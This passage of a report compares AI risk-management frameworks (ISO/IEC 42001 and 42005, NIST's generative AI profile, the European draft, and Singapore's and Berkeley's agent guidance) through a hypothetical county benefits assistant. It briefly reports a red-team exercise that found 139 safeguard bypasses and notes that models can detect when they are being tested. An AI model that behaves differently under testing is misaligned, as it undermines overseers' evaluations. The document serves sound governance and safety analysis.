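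An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, but it must produce a statement of applicability that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify excluding a control by showing that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no law or other external rule requires it. It can also exclude a whole control objective, in general or for a particular system.

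Suppose the vendor holds a 42001 certificate and mentions it in its bid to the county. The vendor builds and sells the assistant but never runs it for the public, so its statement of applicability leaves out the three controls on use. An auditor could reasonably accept this, because those controls suit the county better, and the vendor would keep its certificate. But if the county has no management system of its own, neither organisation has applied the controls that most directly affect the farm worker. The county would learn this only by asking for the statement, and 42001 requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

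The statement is still an improvement on NIST's approach, because an organisation working under 42001 has to write down why it left a control out, and an auditor or a careful customer can challenge that reason.

### What an impact assessment records

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing an AI system's potential consequences for people and society. According to *AI system impact assessment*, a page by the compliance software company Cyberday that paraphrases the clause, the assessment covers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, takes account of the technical, social and legal setting, and feeds into the risk assessment. The clause doesn't provide a form for the assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 supplies the detail, including an example template and a list of types of harm and benefit.

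The table uses clause numbers from the published version of 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The entries on the right are invented.

| Clause | What the organisation records | The county's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3.4 | Intended uses | Questions about food and housing support and the paperwork for them |
| 6.3.5 | Unintended uses | Applicants treat an answer as a decision on their case |
| 6.6.1 | Geographical area and languages | One county; English and Spanish |
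| 6.6.2 | Complexity and constraints of the deployment environment | Small screens, no caseworker at night, new income limits every October |
| 6.7.2 | Directly affected parties | Applicants, and caseworkers who take over conversations |
| 6.7.3 | Other relevant parties | Applicants' children, neighbours who hear about an answer, the food bank |
| 6.8.2 | Benefits and harms | Shorter waits; eligible households that give up |
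| 6.8.3 | System failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse | An outdated eligibility document; a caseworker who copies an answer into a decision letter |
| 6.9 | Measures to address harms and benefits | Callbacks for seasonal earnings; a second person for the October check |

An assessor who completed this form honestly would have described most of the deployment context. The form has rows for the neighbour and for the language in which people ask their questions, which a developer testing in English could easily overlook.

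In the final draft, an intended use is one for which the system "is designed". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use that the developer or provider did not intend but that results from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The farm worker who asks about wages and reads a cautious answer as a refusal is using the assistant for its intended purpose, so the county would have to record this problem among the harms in 6.8.2. An assessor who considered only failures and misuse would probably miss it.

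The final draft also advises organisations to consider a new assessment when circumstances change, such as when a system gets new users, new data or a new operating environment, or when the law changes. It says they should complete the assessment before making the change that prompted it. The county's income limits would prompt a review every October. A new language model would also prompt one if the vendor told the county in time.

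Organisations largely decide when to do the full assessment. They may reserve it for systems they classify as high-risk, as long as they document what "high-risk" means and what triggers an assessment. A county could classify an assistant as low-risk because it only answers questions and never approves or rejects anyone, and so might never fill in the table. A short preliminary assessment could catch the mistake, but only if someone asked what applicants do after reading an answer.

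The two standards also differ on what an impact assessment should do. In 42001, the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses effects on people, while in the final draft of 42005 it only considers them. Clause 6.9, on measures, partly makes up for this weaker wording, but it is optional, like the rest of 42005.

### What the auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (July 2025), sets rules for the companies that audit and certify organisations under 42001. Several of these rules protect the auditor's independence. A certification body may not sell its certification clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. An auditor may point out opportunities for improvement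 but may not recommend specific solutions. These rules make a certificate more credible than an organisation's own claim to follow NIST's framework.

Certificates typically last three years, with surveillance audits every year, according to Dhiman. The auditor checks whether the organisation has the processes that 42001 requires and follows them. This can help in cases like the county's in October, when the new income limits reached the eligibility document nine days late. The county's own plan called for a check whenever the rules changed, and an auditor reading the incident log would see that staff had missed it. 42001 requires corrective actions to remove the cause of a failure and prevent it from happening again, so the auditor would ask what the county had done. Adding a second person to the check would be a good corrective action.

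The same auditor would have more trouble detecting that an applicant had misread a cautious reply. If nobody at the county had thought of that problem, the county would have no procedure or log entry for it. An audit of the management system compares the county's work with the requirements and with the county's own plans. It does not require the auditor to watch applicants use their phones. If the county had set its limit at ten households a month, the auditor would still find a documented criterion, an assessment that met it and a manager's signature.

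Writers on the standard largely agree about this limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but says it does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical equipment. It proposes leaving the audit result unchanged and adding a separate diagnosis of the system's technical security, and it tries this method on the documented incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

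The rules for certifiers also reflect the limit. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a product certification scheme, although it can use its 42001 certificate as part of the evidence. Certification bodies must have insurance or an equivalent to cover damage from organisational failures to comply with 42001, but under the rules this cover "is not product liability". If the vendor printed its certificate number beside the chat window, applicants could easily mistake it for a guarantee of the answers.

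Other kinds of assessment look at the product itself. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has published an AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that assessors use to go through a system step by step. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the catalogue with 42001, which focuses on the organisation. An assessor using the catalogue would examine the assistant's technical characteristics and how it operates. The county would learn more about the product than it can from the vendor's certificate, but it would still have to find out how its own applicants use the assistant.

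A certificate is still useful to a buyer because it shows that an auditor has checked the organisation's internal audits, its management reviews and how it assigns responsibility for AI work. Clause 5.3 requires top managers to assign that responsibility and tell people in the organisation who has it. If "cover" means making someone responsible, 42001 therefore covers more than NIST's framework, at least for work inside the boundary the organisation has drawn. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both documents as a basis for a legal defence.

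There is little evidence on whether certified organisations harm fewer people. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making language model applications accountable, describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

Soler Garrido, De Nigris and colleagues (2024), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, raise the most serious objection to the ISO/IEC standards. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, they argue that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI. The EU's AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They consider these fundamentally different from risks to an organisation's objectives, and want European standards to focus on products and individuals.

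The objection has some basis in the wording of 42001. ISO 31000, the general standard behind the ISO/IEC approach, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", but under clause 6.1.2 the organisation still identifies risks by asking what would help or hinder its AI objectives. It considers the consequences for individuals later, when it analyses those risks.

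The county bought the assistant to shorten its telephone queue. A farm worker who gives up after reading a bad answer will not call again, which shortens the queue and so looks like slight progress toward that objective. A risk assessment that considered only the county's objectives could therefore miss the harm to the farm worker. The county could avoid this by adopting a second objective, such as getting support to every eligible household, but clause 6.1.2 would not require it to.

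Defenders of the standards reply that impact assessment fills this gap. Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing consequences for people, whatever its objectives are. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42005 complements the standards on management systems and risk by focusing on human and societal effects. 42001 also notes that an organisation may use its own sector's definition of risk, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to product safety. The Joint Research Centre published its criticism in 2024, before 42005 came out.

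This reply works well for finding risks but less well for deciding what to do about them. A county that filled in the rows on affected parties and harms would see the farm worker, whatever its objectives were. But the impact assessment feeds into a risk assessment in which the county compares each risk with its own criteria, and a manager can accept the result. Neither document requires that manager to give the lost benefits more weight than the shorter queue.

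42005 also does not meet the researchers' legal concern. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission must first assess the standard and publish it in the EU's Official Journal. A document that contains only guidance, as 42005 currently does, cannot provide this presumption. 42001 contains requirements, and the European standards body CEN approved it without changes as a European standard in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). But a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that the presumption will come from other documents that the European bodies are drafting.

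### The European draft on risk management

One of those documents is prEN 18228, a draft standard on AI risk management from CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its process applies to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure can also count when it affects people in these ways. The scope clause answers the Joint Research Centre's objection almost directly by stating that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

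The draft also covers how a system is used. Companies must analyse its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse (6.2.1 and 6.2.2). Other clauses cover testing in real-world conditions (8.3) and collecting and reviewing information before and after a system reaches the market (12). Misuse is broader here than in 42005 because it includes deliberate misuse and problems that arise when a system interacts with other AI systems. Real-world testing means a temporary trial in the intended context of use, outside a laboratory. The county's trial with 40 applicants in its lobby would come close to this, although most of them would normally ask their questions at home. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), adds that the standard explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

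The draft still has two limits. First, CEN and CENELEC wrote it primarily for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed and sell them under their own name. In the benefits office example, the provider is the vendor, not the county, although the county, as the deployer, could supply information about its applicants. Second, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. A European vendor would have to explain its limit in terms of harm to people, but it would still choose the number, subject to the law.

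The draft is not yet a European standard. Finland's consultation on it ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026 (SFS, *Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal vote closed in June, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, so companies have some time to wait.

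CEN and CENELEC have also adopted a temporary measure to speed up their AI standards, which lets them publish a draft without a formal vote if the consultation on it goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments received during the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. If they publish prEN 18228 this way, an objection that a deployer such as the county raised during the consultation would not change the first edition.

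## How the frameworks were extended to generative systems and agents

NIST's Map function, ISO/IEC 42005 and the European draft all start with a system's purpose. A county can state the purpose of its chat assistant, but the AI company that trained the underlying language model cannot do the same for the model, because other customers use it to draft contracts, tutor schoolchildren and write software. To complete MAP 1.1, the record of purposes and settings, the company would have to list thousands of uses or write something too broad for testers to use.

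This matters because the likelihood and severity of harm both depend on how a model is used. A false sentence about income limits does no damage in a short story, but in the benefits office example it could cost a family $1,500. The AI company can measure how often its model gets facts wrong on a set of test questions, but not how often such errors will reach someone who acts on them. Developers of the most capable models partly avoid this problem with capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards whatever the customer's purpose, but these thresholds cover only the most severe risks.

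In July 2024, NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which covers models that produce new text, images, audio or video. The profile is "cross-sectoral", so it applies to the technology wherever people use it. NIST wrote it under an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile includes only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which evidence existed at the time. It leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

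The profile deals with the missing purpose mainly by leaving whoever deploys the system to describe the context. "AI Deployment" is the only task NIST lists beside MAP 1.1. NIST also suggests that organisations reassess risks when they adapt a model to a new domain, and set up warning systems to detect use in a domain where their earlier assumptions may no longer hold. A vendor could detect such a change by counting the topics people raise with its assistant. The count would show if applicants began asking about immigration status, which nobody had tested. This would be harder for the AI company because it would need to see the county's conversations, and the county might have good privacy reasons to refuse.

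### The twelve risks

NIST names twelve risks and suggests in a footnote that they could be grouped into technical risks from the model, misuse by people, and risks to society or the wider ecosystem. The right-hand column uses this grouping.

| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
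| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated, that may mislead users | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to self-harm or break the law | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and correct or incorrect guesses about people | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Societal |
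| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups or languages; outputs that are too uniform | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unjustified distrust, emotional entanglement, treating a system as human | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | Misuse |
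| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers whom nobody has properly vetted | Technical |

Several of these apply to the county. Spanish-speaking applicants may get worse answers than English-speaking ones. The vendor may not know what data the AI company used, and NIST says that most model developers do not disclose their specific data sources.

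The grouping is less convincing for human-AI configuration, the risk closest to deployment context. An applicant who trusts a wrong answer is using the assistant as the county intended, so "misuse" is a poor label. The label could also lead an organisation to rely on usage rules and filters, the usual responses to misuse, which would not help this applicant.

If the July 2025 White House order to revise the AI Risk Management Framework also applies to NIST's generative AI profile, it would require more deletions there than in the 2023 framework. The profile names misinformation under information integrity, has a separate heading for environmental impacts, and calls for teams that reflect a range of demographic groups. The order names the framework but not the profile, so it is unclear whether it covers both.

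### Models, applications and the wider ecosystem

NIST separately distinguishes risks at the level of an individual model or system, an application built for a specific use, and an ecosystem beyond any single system or organisation. It warns that a measure suited to one level may not suit another. It doesn't assign each of the twelve risks to a level, because the same risk can appear at all of them.

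A false answer about seasonal wages can involve risks at three levels. At the model level, the AI company's training may have left the model prone to making up rules when it has no good source. At the application level, the vendor may have forgotten to instruct the assistant to use only the county's eligibility document. At the ecosystem level, if twenty counties buy assistants built on the same model, a worker who gets a wrong answer in one county may get the same wrong answer in the next. NIST calls this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on one model and so tend to fail together.

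No single county could detect a monoculture from its own records. The AI company or a state agency that compared complaints might notice it. NIST suggests that each organisation keep an updated ranking of its risks, perhaps with special levels for problems such as monoculture. That would remind the county of the risk but would not help it find out what the other nineteen counties had seen.

### How NIST ties actions to subcategories and actors

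Most of the profile consists of tables listing 212 suggested actions under 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each action has a code (MS-2.5-003 is the third action under MEASURE 2.5) and labels showing which of the twelve risks it addresses. Below each subcategory, NIST lists the relevant "AI actor tasks", such as development, deployment, or operation and monitoring.

The actor lists partly specify who should do what, which the framework itself seldom does. But each list covers a whole subcategory, and NIST cautions that not every listed task will apply to every action in it. The lists also name kinds of work rather than organisations. The county deploys the assistant, but the vendor connects it to the county's website, so each could reasonably believe that "AI Deployment" refers to the other.

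MANAGE 3.2 covers monitoring pre-trained models, and its listed tasks are deployment, operation and monitoring, and third-party entities. One action under it is to document the sources of the model's training data and details of how the developer trained the model. Both the county and the vendor would need the AI company's help to do that, and according to NIST, the company probably doesn't publish the sources.

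The profile is more useful to the county as a source of contract terms. Its two subcategories on suppliers list 17 actions, which include notice of serious incidents, a clear assignment of liability when a system changes over time, and clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes. The county's lawyer could draft a contract from these in an afternoon, though the vendor would still have to agree to it.

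NIST's public working group on generative AI focused on governance, testing before deployment, content provenance (tracing where content came from and whether AI produced it) and incident disclosure, and these priorities shaped the choice of actions. More than 30 of the actions mention provenance. They matter for a news agency worried about fake photographs but do little for an applicant who already knows that the answer came from the county's assistant.

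The profile has no actions for some of the subcategories that bear most directly on use, including MAP 3.3 on a targeted scope, MAP 3.5 on human oversight, MEASURE 2.4 on monitoring in production and MANAGE 1.1 on whether to proceed. An organisation that worked from the profile alone would miss them. NIST says that it may add the missing subcategories later and that the framework and Playbook still apply to generative systems.

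NIST wrote in its 2024 generative AI profile that there were no formal channels for reporting incidents, and that public databases decided case by case what to record, sometimes based on the amount of media coverage. The news would not cover a farm worker giving up on an application. NIST asks organisations to log errors and near-misses themselves, and for this kind of harm those logs would probably be the only record.

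### One risk from definition to monitoring

NIST defines confabulation as a system producing false content and presenting it confidently. The term also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same conversation. Many people call this "hallucination", but some commenters told NIST that the word attributes human characteristics to a machine.

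Language models confabulate because they generate text by predicting the next word or part of a word from patterns in their training data. The most probable continuation is often true, but the procedure does not guarantee it. NIST considers the problem especially relevant to long, open-ended answers and to fields that require expert or local knowledge. Benefit rules that differ between counties, for example, require local knowledge. A model may also support a false answer with false reasoning or citations, which makes the answer more persuasive.

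The risk arises when someone believes false content and acts on it. NIST's example is a faulty summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The same summary would do less harm if the doctor checked it against the records, so the risk depends on the hospital's procedures as well as the model.

NIST suggests that, before deployment, an organisation set a minimum performance standard as a condition of approval. The organisation should look at benchmark results when choosing a model, test claims about the model's abilities with validated methods, and avoid drawing conclusions from a few anecdotes. It should also check the sources and citations in the system's answers, and whether each metric measures what it is supposed to. Users should have the system explained to them before they use it, particularly where the stakes are high.

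For the county's assistant, the vendor might compare three models on 500 questions about benefits, with the correct answers written by caseworkers. Suppose the best model gets 97 per cent right and the contract requires 95. If caseworkers also wrote the questions, the score would have the same weakness as the vendor's scripted test on seasonal work, and the county would want a second set of questions in applicants' own words before approving the system.

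After deployment, the organisation should evaluate the system in real-world scenarios to reveal problems that controlled tests miss. It should monitor for confabulation and check that the monitoring works, look for cases where the model fails, and record errors and near-misses. It should retrain or retire a model that performs outside the limits the organisation has set. The county can't retrain the model, so it would ask the vendor to switch models or turn the assistant off.

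NIST attaches the confabulation label to 18 actions: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map. Yet NIST says the harm from confabulation depends on who uses the output and how, which is Map's subject. General Map actions would still prompt the county to describe its applicants, but a manager who filtered the tables by confabulation, a natural way to use them, would get mostly tests.

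The label also fits only some of the county's problems. It does not fit the assistant's repetition of last year's income limits, because the assistant accurately reproduced an outdated document. It also does not fit the case where an applicant mistook a cautious reply for a refusal, because the reply was true. An action under MEASURE 3.3 does address that second case, since it calls for studies of how users perceive a system's content and how they may act on it. NIST classifies that action under human-AI configuration and information integrity.

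### What NIST says about tests that do not match use

In an appendix, NIST warns that the testing methods available in 2024 may be inadequate and may not reflect the context of deployment, and that organisations may not apply them systematically. For instance, developers often reported that a model had passed a professional licensing exam, but NIST points out that a good score on a test designed for humans does not guarantee that the system is valid or reliable in that profession. Similarly, attempts to get round a model's safeguards may reveal weaknesses without showing how dependable the model is in ordinary work.

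NIST gives two reasons why generative systems probably widen the gap between benchmark results and performance in use. Their output is sensitive to the wording of a prompt, as in the county's lobby trial. They also have too many different uses for any fixed benchmark to represent.

Its main remedy is structured public feedback, which takes three forms. Organisations can use focus groups, small studies and surveys, usually early in development. They can run field tests, in which people use the system under conditions that simulate its deployment. NIST says a field test with enough participants can give an estimate of how likely a harm is in real use. Organisations can also use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The quality of the results depends on who the red teamers are, so NIST recommends people who know the field and the social setting, and suggests combining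 experts with members of the public where experts are scarce.

This goes well beyond the 2023 framework's general advice to test under conditions similar to deployment. The two best-developed options are red teaming, in which testers look for the worst output they can obtain, and field testing, which measures what ordinary users get. An organisation that can afford only one might choose red teaming because it produces a list of faults that engineers can fix, but would still not know how often applicants run into those faults.

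### The exercise at CAMLIS

In October 2024, three months after NIST published the profile, red teamers used it to test commercial products at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public evaluations of AI, ran the exercise with a US government partner. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers wanted to find weaknesses in the products and in the providers' security, and to learn whether AI 600-1 was useful as a framework for evaluating generative AI.

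Four model owners submitted products for testing. The organisers built scenarios around office productivity software that used generative models for tasks such as making video from text and reasoning over documents. They chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online exercise, part of NIST's ARIA pilot, and divided them into two teams. The teams tried to produce harmful outputs in six risk categories, then assessed how well the categories had worked as a guide.

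About 40 researchers found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards over two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The result shows that skilled people could repeatedly defeat the safeguards of products on offer in 2024. It provides little information about risk in NIST's sense, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm from the count without knowing the number of attempts, the seriousness of each result and the split between the four products. The researchers were also working hard to cause failures, unlike most office workers.

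More important for the dispute over frameworks, participants reportedly found that NIST had defined some of the risk categories too loosely to apply. The profile's wording makes this plausible. A red teamer can show within minutes that a product reveals private data, but over-reliance develops in a user over weeks. NIST also gives no threshold at which reliance becomes excessive, so two testers could disagree about whether the same conversation shows over-reliance.

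Kennedy and colleagues had expected some trouble of this kind. They designed the exercise partly in response to critics who argue that popular lists of harms are too general to use without adapting them to a particular setting's norms and values. A defender of NIST could reply that a cross-sectoral profile has to be general and that each organisation should write the detailed definitions. But the red teamers were trying to apply the profile to specific office products, as NIST expects its users to do, and they had more training in the task than most deployers.

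The government never published the results. The Decoder reports that political pressure kept them from the public. Donald Trump became president three months after the exercise. The Decoder also notes that new federal guidelines call for the same kind of testing. The political explanation rests on press reporting. Kennedy and colleagues, who described the exercise a year later, gave no reason and referred only to an "undisclosed" government partner. Their outline omits the count and any results by category.

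The decision disadvantages anyone using the profile. NIST could have used the findings to tighten the definitions that failed, and deployers could have avoided relying on those definitions in the meantime. Companies that did not take part also lost the chance to check their own products for the same weaknesses.

### Systems that act

The profile's suggested actions mention autonomous agents once, in a list of security concerns that also includes backdoors and data breaches. By 2026 agents had become ordinary business software. Definitions vary, but an agent usually plans and takes several steps towards a goal set by a user, with some independence in deciding how. It acts through tools, which are connections to other software that let it search a database, send an email or make a payment.

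Suppose the vendor offers the county an upgrade that lets the assistant open an applicant's case file, correct an address, and close applications that have been incomplete for 60 days. Until now, a wrong answer did harm only if an applicant believed it. With the upgrade, the assistant could close a file by mistake without the applicant's involvement. A caseworker who later opened the file might reasonably assume that a colleague had checked it.

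An agent can therefore change the deployment context that the county described in its Map file. The agent itself also changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent's risk profile shifts when its underlying model, tools, access credentials or environment change. An impact assessment from March may no longer describe the system in use in June. The same paper criticises the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which leaves banks and their regulators without a shared vocabulary for these systems.

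### Singapore's framework for deployers

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for agents at Davos in January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

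IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. The county's upgraded assistant would have a small action-space, with three permitted actions, but considerable autonomy if it could close files without approval. The county could reduce the danger by limiting either one.

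IMDA then lists factors that affect how severe and how likely a failure would be. Severity depends on the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether they are reversible. Likelihood rises with autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and exposure to untrusted data. It also rises when an outside party provides or operates the agent, because the deployer can see and control less. This list is more concrete than NIST's bare definition of risk.

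In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos applied this method to its internal IT help desk. It scored every type of request by the severity of an error, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, an agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

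The county could copy this scheme, but it would have to be careful about what it counts as "reversible". Closing a family's file may leave them without food support for a month, and reopening the file would not undo that harm. But because a caseworker can reopen it with one click, the closure could look suitable for automation. IMDA partly anticipates this problem when it warns that changes are hard to undo if they trigger later obligations, but its examples are contracts and sales. A deployer thinking mainly about its own databases could still classify the closure as low-risk.

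The framework also covers how human supervision can weaken over time. People who approve an agent's proposals all day tend to stop reading them, a form of automation bias. IMDA recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If a caseworker approved 200 closures at three seconds each, the county would know that the caseworker was no longer really reviewing them.

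### Berkeley's profiles and the division of work

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written their own profiles for use with NIST's framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers models with no single intended use, so its guidance is mainly for the companies that develop them. This version is the profile's first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*.

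In February 2026, Nada Madkour and five co-authors released a second Berkeley profile, this one for agents. They argue that many existing frameworks concentrate on models and may not be sufficient for systems whose risks also come from their tools, their surroundings and other agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile grades autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. It calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and managed permissions at the top two levels. Like Singapore's framework, the profile is voluntary, although PPC Land writes that it "mandates" such measures.

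The two documents on agents divide the work differently.

| Who | Berkeley's agentic profile | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Build in defences for planning, reasoning and tool use | Take on responsibilities that the deployer defines with its suppliers |
| Builder or vendor of the agent | Disclose the risks of the agent's workflow; assess its security | The same, with technical controls during development and tests before deployment |
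| Deployer | Put safeguards for agents in the purchase contract; require disclosure of autonomy levels | Choose suitable uses; limit tools and permissions; set points for human approval; roll out gradually and monitor |
| User | Give clear objectives; read approval prompts; help audit the agent | Use the agent responsibly, with information and training from the deployer |

Berkeley's researchers assign tasks to each party in the supply chain, which comes close to settling what NIST left open when it called for shared responsibility. In the county's case, the vendor would have to disclose that the upgraded assistant can close files without approval, and the county would have to ask about it. IMDA's guidance is mainly for deployers. It suits a bank or a large employer with engineers who can restrict an agent's permissions, but a county with two IT staff would depend on the vendor to carry out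 nearly all of it.

Neither approach gives much protection to people who never chose to use the agent. A farm worker applying for benefits, for example, sees no approval prompt and receives no training. Both documents provide for monitoring after deployment, which might catch a wrongly closed file. The county could also require a letter and a chance to reply before an application is closed, but it would have to devise that rule itself or take it from benefits law.

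According to PPC Land, Madkour and her colleagues acknowledge that the methods for carrying out their advice are immature. Agents can work faster than people can review, and models can detect when they are being tested, which weakens the tests. Detailed logs help investigators but can also become a form of surveillance. For the county, a complete log of the assistant's actions would include the income, address and family circumstances of everyone who asked for help. The researchers recommend recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it, and limiting how long anyone may keep it.

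## The argument that frameworks miss the conditions of use

Singapore and Berkeley, in their guidance on agents, tell organisations to consider the people and settings around an AI system, as NIST does in its framework. Sociotechnical critics doubt that this is enough. They argue that harm usually arises from how technology, staff, rules and affected people interact, so an organisation can examine each one competently and still fail to foresee the harm.

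### Five errors of abstraction

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what lies outside it. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse one piece of software for many purposes. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction misleads researchers who want to build fair algorithms, because fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, not of the software alone. The paper describes five errors, which it calls traps. Most of its examples concern risk assessment tools, which give American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date.

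| Error | What designers fail to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Model the whole system in which fairness matters | A tool treats groups equally, but judges follow its scores only some of the time |
| Portability | Check that a tool suits a new setting | A developer reuses a hiring algorithm to score defendants |
| Formalism | Allow for meanings that mathematics cannot capture | Journalists and a vendor judge one risk score by different measures of fairness, and no calculation can choose between them |
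| Ripple effect | Anticipate how a tool changes the people around it | Judges defer to a score because it looks more rigorous than a probation officer's opinion |
| Solutionism | Consider doing without the technology | A court buys a risk tool to reduce detention before trial, when it could simply release people charged with non-violent offences |

The framing error is the most important for risk frameworks. Suppose a developer promises that racial disparity will stay below a certain percentage if a court uses the recommended thresholds for low, medium and high risk. The promise covers only the scores, but the defendant cares whether the judge orders release, bail or detention. If judges override the score more often for one group, the promise fails even though the tool works as before.

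Selbst and colleagues were writing about research on algorithms four years before NIST published its framework, and NIST's text avoids some of these errors. An organisation that records intended settings under MAP 1.1 and keeps to a targeted scope under MAP 3.3 would find it hard to commit the portability error. NIST also addresses solutionism by telling organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, but it puts this step under Manage, whereas Selbst and colleagues would have designers start with it. A county benefits office that followed NIST's functions in their printed order could spend months describing its chat assistant before anyone seriously compared it with hiring two temporary telephone staff.

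The other errors are easier to make while following the framework. The county's limit of two deterred households a month is convenient for testing, but applicants never had a chance to dispute it, and Selbst and colleagues consider the chance to dispute a definition part of fairness. The county's Map file also describes the office as it was before the assistant was introduced. If the telephone queue shrinks, the department may cut telephone staff, and applicants who can't use the chat will wait longer than before. NIST calls for monitoring and for estimates of impact, so the county could catch this ripple effect, but only if someone thought to monitor the telephone queue as well as the assistant.

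### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with aircraft, nuclear plants and other complex systems, many of them partly run by software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. The first is that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates this with facial recognition. If its owners want to persecute a group, it does more damage as it becomes more accurate. Weather models, by contrast, are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

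Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact and can't be judged from any one part alone. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs, applies this idea to AI through a series of past disasters. In one, Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

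The Boeing case is strong evidence that test results from one setting may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that harm can occur when every part works, because a faulty sensor reading set off the subsystem in both crashes.

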